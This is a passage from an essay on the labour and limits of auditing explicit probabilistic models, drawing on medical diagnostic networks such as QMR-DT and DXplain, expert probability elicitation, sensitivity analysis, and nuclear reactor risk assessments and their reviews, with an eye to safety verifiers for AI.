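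The calculation also assumes that the knowledge base contains every significant disease. QMR's developers thought they would need about 750 diseases to cover the most important problems of internal medicine, over 200 more than QMR-DT had. The calculated leak is therefore too low for findings that a missing disease often causes, which are the findings where the leak matters most.

The team used records of about 192,000 patients discharged from US hospitals in 1984 to set the base rates of the diseases. Only about 60% of the disease names closely matched the categories in those records. The team looked through the rest for gross outliers and adjusted some rates by clinical judgement.

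The builders of the resulting network openly listed its flaws. They left out QMR's links between diseases, so the network treats heart failure as no more likely in a patient with a badly narrowed aortic valve. They also made every finding an effect of disease, so an arrow runs from heart attack to a history of smoking. A physician who wants a ranked list of diagnoses can accept that arrow, because smoking still raises the probability of a heart attack. But it would be a serious error in a world model, which has to predict what happens when somebody acts. The arrow implies that preventing heart attacks would change who has smoked, and that preventing smoking would have no effect on heart attacks.

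Li, Haug and Warner (1994) corrected this kind of error when they converted Iliad, a diagnostic program from the University of Utah, into a network. *Automated Transformation of Probabilistic Knowledge for a Medical Diagnostic System* describes their software, which represented smoking and other risk factors as causes. The network was up to 36 levels deep, compared with two in QMR-DT, because Iliad's profiles already included intermediate conditions between diseases and findings.

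Iliad stored probabilities from the start, so the Utah team had no scores to translate. But the conversion revealed that some of these probabilities didn't fit the patients they were meant to describe. Iliad's rules of calculation were partly improvised, and its developers had adjusted many of the probabilities until the program gave good answers, so the adjusted numbers compensated for errors in the rules. To an auditor, Iliad's probabilities would have looked like facts about patients, and good test results would have seemed to support them. Li and colleagues began replacing the doubtful probabilities with estimates from a hospital database.

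### The tests of QMR-DT

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991), in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, compared QMR-DT with QMR, starting with 62 cases from a continuing education service for physicians. They dropped 15 because QMR's knowledge base didn't contain the diagnosis, six more because INTERNIST-1's didn't, and three because the patient had several diseases. They used 15 of the remaining 38 during development and kept 23 for the test, in which each program ranked the possible diagnoses.

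| Rank of the correct diagnosis | QMR | QMR-DT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Top five | 21 | 18 |
| Top ten | 21 | 20 |
| Top twenty | 22 | 20 |

The difference in ranks was not statistically significant, but with only 23 cases the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Neither program had a completely fair test. QMR's developers designed it for physicians to use interactively, but here it had one attempt per case. QMR-DT used an older vocabulary that had terms for more than 40 kinds of heart murmur but none for "no murmur", so the testers recorded "no murmur" by marking one common kind as absent. Still, the results support the team's main claim that they could turn a large set of improvised scores into a probabilistic model without an obvious loss of accuracy.

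The dropped cases are better evidence about scope. The service wrote its cases to teach current practice in internal medicine, which these programs were supposed to cover, yet 21 of the 62 diagnoses were missing from at least one of the two knowledge bases. Even with perfect ranking, QMR-DT could not have listed the correct diagnosis in more than 66% of the original cases.

Middleton and colleagues also changed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Giving every disease the same base rate made no significant difference, but setting every leak to 0.00001 did. The number of correct diagnoses in the top twenty fell from 20 to 16, and a case of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, dropped from 1st place to 352nd. This was a harsh test, because the median leak in QMR-DT was about twenty times higher, and the team acknowledged that another value might have given different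 ranks. Still, the result suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on its leaks, which were all based on one person's judgements of 44 findings.

Running the cases also exposed an error that a reader could easily have missed. The network assigned zero probability to primary aldosteronism, a hormonal disorder, in a man who had it. The hospital records, rounded to the nearest thousand or so, showed 3,000 discharged patients with the disease, 3,000 of them women. The team's method calculated the number of men by subtraction, which gave zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the network would have missed the disease in every man. The team replaced the zero with an estimate of 1,000 male patients.

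Another failure came from the network's structure. *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1990) discusses a patient with thyroid cancer, a diagnosis that QMR-DT ranked 57th. The patient had a raised level of a thyroid hormone, which the network could explain by an inflamed thyroid but not by thyroid cancer. The intended explanation was the patient's contraceptive pill. QMR-DT included both pill use and the raised hormone level as findings but had no link between them. QMR also lacked the link, but it ranked the cancer second because its cruder scoring penalised the unexplained finding less.

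*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) tested QMR-DT on a harder set of 20 published hospital cases. Many of the patients had several diseases, and autopsies had established the diagnoses. The paper compared noisy-OR with two other ways of combining the same probabilities. One assumes that the patient has a single disease. The other judges each disease separately, as QMR's scoring in effect did, so a finding explained by one disease still counts fully toward the others.

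In the first case, noisy-OR gave five diseases a probability above 50%. The method that judges diseases separately gave 43 of the 50 leading candidates a probability that high, and the single-disease method gave none. An auditor who had approved every number in the knowledge base would have had no reason to expect such different answers.

Noisy-OR agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three of the 20 cases it ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th out of 534. Heckerman and Shwe point out that an autopsy shows what the patient had, which isn't always the best conclusion from the evidence available beforehand. That could explain some of the low ranks, though 212th is hard to explain this way alone.

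All of these tests checked outputs. Most of the people who examined individual entries had written or converted them, and neither part of the 1991 paper reports that outsiders read the 40,740 links. Myers considered a complete and accurate knowledge base the most important requirement, because the program counts a finding against any disease whose profile omits it. Builders found many omissions by running cases, which works well for common diseases but less well for rare ones, because few cases involve them.

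### Four programs in 1994 and what followed

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) reports a larger test of QMR, Iliad, DXplain and Meditel, all commercially available at the time. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases of real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. The four programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. These rates cover all the cases, so a program may have missed a diagnosis because it ranked the disease too low or because it didn't contain the disease. The 21 cases dropped in 1991 suggest that missing diseases may have caused a large share of the misses.

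The programs' lists were also long. On average, the experts judged only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant, and each program listed fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own list. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2017) adds that the correct diagnosis was among the top five or ten suggestions in only about 35% to 45% of cases. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had overlooked and then accepted as relevant.

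Berner and colleagues concluded that physicians should use such programs if they can pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. A later trial of physicians using QMR fits that advice. According to AHRQ's summary of *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (1999), the physicians did better on the cases that the program handled well, which suggests that it served as a prompt. A prompt can be useful even with a third of the diseases missing, because the physician knows about many of the missing ones. But a verifier that relies on a world model can only check for harms that the model represents.

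Later studies found broadly similar results. A 2016 meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, estimated the rate of correct diagnoses at 68% for DXplain, 64% for QMR and 62% for Iliad. Results varied widely between studies, and the 95% interval for Iliad runs from 38% to 86%. INTERNIST-1 was not on the market, and few internists used diagnostic programs of any kind.

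Massachusetts General Hospital has developed DXplain since the 1980s, and it now runs in the cloud. It has more than 2,680 disease profiles, over four times as many as QMR had in 1989, along with 6,100 findings and hundreds of thousands of data points that connect them. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. The cases were unpublished, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses.

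| Correct diagnosis on the list | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 20 of 36 | 15 | 14 |
| With laboratory results | 26 of 36 | 23 | 21 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Feldman and colleagues come from the hospital that makes DXplain. To limit bias, six physicians from outside the DXplain team picked out the findings, and the two team members who entered them didn't know the diagnoses. The language models date from March 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. Rao and colleagues later tested newer ones, and HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that these models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the alternatives.

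The comparison is more useful as a check on DXplain's knowledge base. All 36 diagnoses were in it, a clear advance on 1991, yet DXplain failed to list nine of them for any version of the case. Some failures were understandable, such as a rare disease with only vague symptoms, or a brain haemorrhage with a scan that showed no haemorrhage. Others came from errors in the entries. The profile for cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of blood proteins, lacked one of its laboratory findings. The profile for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. Specialists who read the two profiles closely might well have noticed these errors, but both errors remained after about four decades of development and use. Feldman and colleagues suggest asking language models to justify the correct diagnoses that DXplain missed, so that its developers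 can trace more of these errors.

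## The human cost of supplying and checking the numbers

QMR-DT's builders could start from scores that physicians had spent years assigning. Most teams have no such scores and must ask experts for each probability, a process called elicitation. Renooij reports in *Probability elicitation for belief networks* that drawing the graph with experts is feasible but getting the numbers is far harder.

Published studies often report a different probability from the one a network needs. A paper may report that 70% of patients with a cancer smoke, when the network needs the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Experts can estimate the missing probabilities, but their estimates have known biases. People overestimate the probability of events that come to mind easily, such as plane crashes, and they stay too close to whatever number they start from. Overconfidence is worst near 0% and 100%.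 Feedback can partly correct these biases, but many variables in a network can't be observed, so there is no right answer to compare the expert's estimate with.

Not everyone singles out the numbers. Neil and colleagues concentrate on the graph and offer reusable patterns, called idioms, for building it.

### The oesophageal cancer network

The best-documented case is a network that estimates the stage of a patient's oesophageal cancer from symptoms and test results. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes how two oncologists supplied the 900 probabilities for the network's 39 variables.

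The team first spent over a year, on and off, trying standard methods without success. When the oncologists marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks evenly. They couldn't picture 100 patients with a rare combination of features. The team also tried lotteries, in which an expert chooses between two gambles while the interviewer adjusts the odds until the expert has no preference. These took too long, and some involved situations the oncologists found unethical.

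In the method that worked, the oncologists read each question in plain words, such as how likely a short tumour of a certain shape is to have reached a certain layer of the oesophageal wall. Each question appeared beside a scale with both words and numbers, on which "probable" was near 85% and "improbable" near 15%. The oncologists could also state a trend, for example that patients with one type of tumour are 10% worse off than patients with another. The team calculated 241 of the 900 probabilities from such trends.

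The oncologists now gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour and finished in five interviews of about two hours. Building the graph had taken 11 interviews of two to four hours, so with a good method, supplying the numbers took less of the experts' time than building the graph. Much of the work had moved to the interviewers, who spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing the results. Over five interviews, that adds up to 60 to 75 hours, or four to five minutes per number.

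The scale probably influenced the answers. Excluding zeros and ones, a fifth of the probabilities that the oncologists gave directly were numbers printed on it. The scale had no mark between 0 and 15%, although the oncologists used "improbable" for 5% or less. They never seemed to want values very close to 0 or 1, yet 412 of the 900 probabilities were exactly 0 or 1. Of these, 144 belong to the stage variable, which is defined by other variables. An auditor should check the other 268 carefully, since a mistaken zero would do as much damage here as it did for QMR-DT's male patients with aldosteronism.

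The team checked the experts' probabilities against the records of 156 patients. The records had enough data to estimate only 368 of the 900 probabilities. For 250 of those (68%), the experts' value fell within the 95% confidence interval, though the intervals were wide (0.25 on average). If the experts had been right throughout, the share should have been close to 95%. The records also contained errors, which may explain some of the mismatches.

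In the first test the network gave the recorded stage for 80 of the 156 patients, or 51%. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999, posted online in 2013), an earlier paper by the same team, had reported 61% of 155. The team then corrected mistakes in the records, added three variables for missing diagnostic tests, and entered some facts that the first test had left out. The result rose to 132 of 156, or 85%, because of better data and wider scope, not more precise numbers. The 85% is probably optimistic, since the same patients' records had exposed the problems.

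### Finding the numbers that matter

Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers need the most care. The analyst varies one number and watches whether the answer moves. In the smoke detector network, let x be the probability that the detector sounds with neither fire nor burnt toast. Then

P(fire | alarm) = 0.00954 / (0.04914 + 0.891x).

Raising x from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the probability of fire after an alarm from 16% to 10%. If the detector's true chance of sounding when there is both a fire and burnt toast were 0.50 instead of the builder's estimate of 0.99, that probability would fall only from 16.4% to 15.7%. A builder's limited time is therefore better spent on checking the estimate for false alarms.

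The priorities depend on the question, however. If someone hears the alarm and sees burnt toast, x drops out of the calculation. The same change from 0.99 to 0.50 now halves the probability of fire, from 2.4% to 1.2%.

Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001, posted online in 2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, found this effect on a large scale in the oesophageal network, which by then had 42 variables and 932 probabilities. With no patient data entered, only 206 of the probabilities could affect the stage. With a patient's data entered, as many as 826 could, and which ones differed between patients. An auditor can therefore skip most of the numbers if only one question matters, but may have to read nearly all of them if the model must answer many.

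For one patient, lowering one probability from 0.05 to 0.048 changed the most likely stage, and possibly the treatment. The experts had rounded most of their numbers to the nearest 0.05. Two stages were evidently nearly equally likely for this patient, so almost any change could have altered the result. For another patient, a similar probability could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the most likely stage.

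*Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) recommends collecting rough numbers, finding the influential ones, refining those, and repeating until the network behaves well enough, more precision isn't worth the effort, or the experts know no more. This saves a lot of labour but, like Mahoney and Laskey's ranking of inputs, misses the effects of combined errors. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues) therefore reconsiders an older approach, which draws all the numbers at random from plausible ranges and records the spread of the answers.

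### Robust diagnoses and fragile small probabilities

In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996), Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues had used that approach on parts of CPCS-BN that deal with liver and bile diseases. A companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996, posted online in 2013), gives the details. The three test networks had two, three and four diseases and between 42 and 245 variables.

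The researchers added random noise to the base-10 logarithm of each probability's odds, p/(1 − p). At the lowest of three noise levels, with a standard deviation of 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.80 into about 0.98 or 0.29. The typical factor is 100 at the next level and 1,000 at the highest. They added noise separately to the link probabilities, the leaks and the base rates of diseases, and ran their test cases through 273 networks.

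The score was the average probability that a network assigned to the true state of each disease, present or absent. With all the evidence available, the networks without added noise averaged 0.978. Noise lowered the score only modestly considering how extreme the noise was, but the score fell sharply when the highest level was applied to the leaks or base rates. Henrion and colleagues concluded that builders should care more about including the right diseases, findings and connections than about precise numbers. Later experience with the oesophageal network fits this advice.

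The results don't establish that the networks' small probabilities were accurate, partly because the score, which is the average probability given to the correct answer, can reward inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a disease is present in 70% of patients with certain findings. A network that always gives it 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A second network that gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half, at random, also scores 0.58 because its errors cancel out. A third that always gives 100% scores highest, at 0.70, although it is wrong about 30% of the patients. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which an honest probability gets the best expected score.

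The other reason is that such a score measures absolute differences. If noise turns a risk of 1 in 1,000 into 1 in 10,000, the score changes by less than 0.001 and the ranking of diagnoses probably stays the same, so a physician wouldn't notice. But a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 1 in 2,000 would now allow an action it should have blocked.

The tests also favored the networks in other ways. The team generated its cases from CPCS-BN itself, so the graph was correct by construction, apart from the parts left out of the smaller networks. The noise was independent for each number, while real experts may err in the same direction on many numbers. The task was diagnosis, where many findings can jointly outweigh one bad number. Henrion and colleagues warn that prediction may be more sensitive to errors in the numbers, and a world model is used mainly for prediction.

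Later work found less robustness. In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) tested three networks for diagnosing aircraft systems and found some more sensitive than researchers had believed. They also argue that average probabilities are a poor measure of sensitivity when the original values are close to zero or one. Van der Gaag and Renooij say that their results contradict the earlier suggestion of high robustness, and that sensitivity may vary between applications.

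### CovidSim

CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London for predicting how epidemics spread, helped turn UK policy towards suppressing the coronavirus in March 2020. It isn't a Bayesian network, but somebody still had to supply values for its 940 parameters.

A 2021 analysis narrowed CovidSim's 940 parameters to the 19 that mattered most, but it did not vary all 940. Many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the coronavirus simulations, and the analysts relied partly on CovidSim's developers to choose 60 worth testing. Exploratory runs then reduced the 60 to 19. Most of the 940 were therefore ignored on the basis of expert judgement rather than a test.

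The analysts gave each of the 19 parameters a plausible range and ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. Three parameters explained about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before patients isolate, and the effect of social distancing on contacts.

The relative spread of the predictions was about three times the average relative spread of the inputs in the first scenario and twice in the second. Some amplification is normal when many uncertain inputs combine. If a model only multiplied 19 independent inputs with the same average spread, the spread would grow by a factor of about five.

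More seriously, even the wide range of predictions didn't cover the actual UK death toll well in either scenario. The original report had not claimed to forecast deaths for the coming months, and the scenarios did not match what happened. Still, the result shows the limit of checking numbers, because the analysts had allowed for uncertainty in the influential parameters. The remaining error had to come from the model's structure or from the assumed policies and starting conditions.

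### How long would an audit take?

As an illustration, suppose reviewers check 40,000 links, about as many as QMR-DT has, and spend five minutes on each, about as long as the interviewers on the oesophageal network spent on each number. The review would take 3,333 hours, or nearly two person-years, far less than the 20 person-years that went into QMR's knowledge base.

If 1% of the links are wrong, there are 400 errors, and reviewers who catch 90% of them leave 40. A second team with the same success rate would cut that to four, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first team's. If both teams trust the same mistaken textbook, they will approve the same wrong link.

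Reviewers also need to look for what the model leaves out. Suppose it has 100 modules, each covering one group of diseases, and reviewers spend an hour on each pair of modules looking for missing or wrong connections between them. Checking all 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs would take 4,950 hours, which is longer than checking all the links. Doubling the number of modules and links would then more than triple the total work, because the number of pairs would roughly quadruple.

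| Task | 100 modules, 40,000 links | 200 modules, 80,000 links |
|---|---|---|
| Links, five minutes each | 3,333 hours | 6,667 hours |
| Pairs of modules, one hour each | 4,950 hours | 19,900 hours |
| Total | 8,283 hours | 26,567 hours |
| Person-years of 2,000 hours | 4.1 | 13.3 |

Some interactions involve three modules at once, as when two drugs are dangerous together only in patients with a kidney disease. The smaller model has 161,700 sets of three, and checking them all at an hour each would take 81 person-years. Nobody would do this, because most modules have little to do with each other. Experts would instead check the combinations that look plausible to them, and the audit would miss any interaction they left out.

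The labor of reading the numbers is therefore not a strong argument against auditing a model of QMR-DT's size. Four person-years is a modest amount of work for a system that could do serious harm. The errors that remain after the audit and the interactions nobody thinks to look for are more worrying.

### Language models as a source of probabilities

Language models can supply a probability in seconds. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested how good such numbers are on 80 published Bayesian networks of up to 50 variables. The models received the graph and a description of each variable and had to fill in the probability tables.

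The researchers used KL divergence to compare the result with the published tables. It is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two distributions differ more. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all beat the simplest baseline, which gave every value of a variable the same probability. Asking about each value separately and rescaling the answers to add up to one usually worked best. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. All these models are old now, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

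The estimates became much more useful when combined with data. The method treats a language model's estimate as a number of imaginary observations. For example, if the model estimates 30% and the researcher gives that the weight of ten cases, it counts as three positives out of ten. If four of five real cases are positive, the combined estimate is (3 + 4) / (10 + 5), or 47%. Combining the estimates with as few as three real records beat both the language model alone and 30 records alone. With 10,000 records, the data alone did best.

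Nafar and colleagues also tested classification on nine datasets, scored by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. With the simpler of two graph designs, the average score was 0.50 for random guessing, 0.61 for GPT-4o's probabilities, 0.69 for ten records, and 0.72 for the probabilities and records together. GPT-4o's probabilities were therefore informative, but less so than ten records.

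Equal probabilities are a weak baseline, and the published tables may be inaccurate, since experts may have guessed many of them. The language models may also have seen some of the networks in training. They failed to beat the simple baselines on a network that estimates the risk of dust explosions in industry, which is close to the kind of risk a safety model must estimate. KL divergence also gives little weight to errors about rare events. Giving 60% for a true probability of 50% adds about 14 times as much to the divergence as giving 1 in 10,000 for a true risk of 1 in 1,000. Nafar and colleagues say that beating equal probabilities does not qualify the models for safety-critical use, where people should treat the numbers only as initial estimates.

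Language models might do better at checking the builders' numbers, a use the study did not test. A reviewer could have a language model estimate all 40,000 links, then read only those where its estimate differs greatly from the builders'. If a tenth of the links differed that much, reading them would take 333 hours, compared with 3,333 for the full set. This method would miss any error that the language model shares with the builders, and such errors are likely wherever both learned from the same literature.

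## Reactor risk models and their independent reviews

Nuclear power provides the strongest case of large explicit models that outsiders review regularly. These models, called probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), describe how equipment failures and human errors combine into accidents and estimate how often each accident would happen. Builders of diagnostic networks could test their models on patients, but reactor core melts, the main subject of a PRA, are so rare that reviewers have little to compare its estimates with and mostly have to examine the model itself.

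### Event trees, fault trees and cut sets

Take a reactor that loses its normal cooling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. It has two backup pumps, A and B. Either pump can cool the core alone, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing when the operators need it. An event tree starts from the loss of cooling (the initiating event) and follows each possible course of events forward in time. If the pumps fail independently, the frequencies are:

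- A works: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 a year, and the core is safe
- A fails and B works: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 a year, and the core is safe
- both fail: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 (10⁻⁵) a year, and the core overheats

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. Its branches meet at gates. An AND gate passes on a failure only if all its inputs have failed, while an OR gate does so if any input has failed. Here, backup cooling fails if pump A AND pump B fail, and pump A fails if its motor OR its valve fails. The branches end in basic events, which are failures the builders don't break down further.

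A fault tree is in effect a Bayesian network of yes/no variables in which the tables for the gates contain only zeros and ones. The builders supply one probability for each basic event and none for the gates, so a reviewer has far fewer numbers per variable to read than in a network like MILDEW. More of the reviewer's work is checking that the gates are right and that no basic event is missing.

Now suppose both pumps need the same battery to start. The battery fails with probability 0.001, each motor with probability 0.006 and each valve with probability 0.003, so each pump still fails with a probability of about 0.01. Software can then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that cause the accident once the initiating event has happened. The failures of the battery and motor A don't form a minimal cut set, because the battery's failure alone is enough to cause the accident.

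| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.1 × 0.001 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Motor A and motor B | 0.1 × 0.006 × 0.006 | 0.036 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Motor A and valve B | 0.1 × 0.006 × 0.003 | 0.018 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Valve A and motor B | 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.006 | 0.018 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Valve A and valve B | 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.003 | 0.009 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | 1.081 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, eleven times the figure for independent pumps, although the battery causes only a tenth of each pump's failures.

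An engineer can find the battery on a drawing, but other shared causes are harder to see, such as a faulty batch of parts or a repair crew that makes the same mistake on both pumps. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and a PRA may have to allow for them with a rough estimate, such as 10% of all failures. If the true share were 5%, the frequency of core damage would be about 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so the estimated frequency depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

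Common causes also limit the value of extra equipment. If failures are independent, a third pump cuts the frequency a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁷ a year. If all three pumps depend on the same battery, the frequency falls only from 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.00 × 10⁻⁴. Dalrymple and colleagues use the independent case to show how redundancy lowers risk. Their arithmetic is correct, but a world model that assumed independence would support a much stronger guarantee than is warranted for pumps that share a battery.

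Five cut sets are easy to read, but a model with 2,000 basic events has about two million possible pairs and 1.3 billion possible sets of three, so reviewers depend on software to find the ones that matter. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, write that a real reactor may have billions of possible paths through its logic, or more. In their view, every method of analysis is a way of selecting a manageable part of that logic. They add that yes/no logic fits some failures badly, since a valve may leak instead of sticking open or shut, and fires vary in size.

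### The first reactor risk study

Lewis and colleagues were reviewing the first PRA. A 1957 government report had estimated how bad a large reactor accident could be, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate how likely one was. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, began a study of both questions, partly to advise Congress on accident liability law. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed it. Some officials were uneasy about the project. A history from the American Nuclear Society (ANS) quotes one of them, Stephen Hanauer, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

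The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator in January 1975 and published its *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, that October. The study had taken three years and millions of dollars, and the printed report was nearly a foot thick. In its press release, the NRC put the annual chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion.

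One of the study's successes was identifying a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow only one way, as the largest contributor to the probability of a core melt in pressurised water reactors. The reactors with this problem had received attention by 1978. An engineer could use the finding about the valve without believing the figure of one in five billion, because the model only had to identify the largest contributor correctly.

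### What the Lewis reviewers could and could not check

Critics attacked both the study and the handling of more than 1,800 pages of comments on its draft. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, the agency appointed seven reviewers in July 1977, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. They came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute. The group included both previous critics and defenders of the study, and its review took over a year.

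The reviewers judged the method sound but found it "very difficult to follow the detailed thread of any calculation". The report had no index, and a reader looking for the basis of a number had to search the main report and then one appendix after another, often without finding it. About thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, and another appendix referred readers to both copies without mentioning that they were identical.

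Where the reviewers could trace a calculation, they found some serious errors. The study team had claimed that after one type of accident, the concentration of radioactive strontium carried by groundwater into a small river would be well below the legal limit for drinking water. But the team's own figures implied a release of over 100 curies a day into a river carrying about 32 billion litres a day, which is about 3 billionths of a curie per litre, or ten times the limit. The earthquake analysis assumed that a core melt required at least two safety systems to fail, but left out a factor for the number of possible pairs, which would be 45 for ten systems, for example.

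Another error is in the final version's estimate of how close a 1975 fire came to causing a core melt. The fire, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that March, disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four of eleven relief valves failed after five and a half hours. The team treated the time of failure as random with an average of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% probability (1 − 1/e) that the valves would have failed sooner, when the danger was greater. But the valves ran on compressed air from one tank, and they stopped when the operators had used it up. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank. The same formula would give it about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

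They also looked at evidence that fault trees work. The team had published a graph of 50 predicted failure rates, all within a factor of four of the observed rates. The predictions turned out to be for simple devices such as meters and switches, where one component with a known failure rate determines the result. The graph is therefore little evidence of whether a tree with many gates is right.

Human error was harder to review. The study's results depended heavily on it, but none of the seven reviewers was an expert in the subject. They consulted several specialists, who generally thought the estimates were well done, but the reviewers concluded that nobody had yet reviewed the estimates in substance. So even this unusually thorough audit relied on other people's impressions for one of the most important parts of the model.

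The reviewers couldn't say whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study made little allowance for the plant's staff improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry, and often used cautious figures taken from regulation. But it also treated common-cause failures poorly and may have missed whole types of accident. The reviewers could not weigh these errors against each other, but they were certain that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

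They blamed this partly on poor data and statistics, and partly on the choice of experts. The team that estimated cancer deaths, for example, represented too narrow a range of scientific opinion. It assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers. Assuming instead that radiation multiplies the existing cancer rate would have raised the estimates by a factor of 1.5 to 4. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

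Some analysts thought the direction of the error could be known. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compares the Lewis Committee's review with earlier ones from the electricity industry's research institute. It estimates that the average risk in the study was probably 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too narrow. If so, the study was cautious overall but overconfident about its precision.

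Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, separately questioned in a footnote whether the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could establish. The largest commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. Like a clean sample of 300 parameters from PATHFINDER, that record could rule out rates much above 1% (per reactor-year in this case), but it could not show that the rate was far lower. Any claim of one in 10,000 or one in a million had to come from the model. Similarly, claims that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely would have to come from the world model, because experience alone could not establish them.

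### The regulator's response

The NRC accepted the findings of the review by Lewis and colleagues in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The agency withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis and colleagues had described as a soothing document for the public, and no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. It required its staff to examine how far past decisions had relied on the study and to include the Lewis review with any further copies they sent out.

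But the NRC also supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use it to compare designs or rank accidents, as long as gaps in the data didn't invalidate the comparison. They could use it to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. This distinction is important for guaranteed safe AI because a verifier that has to keep the probability of harm below a fixed limit needs an absolute probability, not just a ranking of dangers.

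The study had found that small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had considered these rankings among its most useful results and complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities didn't adequately reflect them. Two months after the policy statement, all three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

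The NRC's next major risk study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and went through much more review. The NRC published a draft in February 1987 and substantially changed the analysis and the report in response to comments. A second version followed in 1989, with two more peer reviews. The NRC requested one of them because it planned to use the study's results in its policy on severe accidents.

Herbert Kouts led the committee for that review and had previously served on the Lewis review. The final version of NUREG-1150, which includes the NRC's responses to reviewers, quotes the committee's praise for the report and its use of experts from outside the project. Consulting these experts addressed part of the earlier complaint about a narrow range of opinion. But several rounds of outside review over several years were practical only for a handful of plants.

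### Peer review as a routine

The industry therefore developed a much quicker review process. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Peer Review Process Guidance* (2006), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, describes the process, which owners of boiling water reactors had devised in the 1990s. It takes ten weeks from the first letter to the final report, but the review team spends only one of those weeks at the plant.

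Five or six reviewers from other utilities and contractors grade eleven areas, such as initiating events, human reliability and the process for keeping the model up to date, but they don't give the model an overall grade. Reviewers can walk through the plant to look for equipment that a single fire or flood could disable, and can ask the model's builders to run it with different inputs. This lets them check the model's structure, numbers, calculations and supporting evidence.

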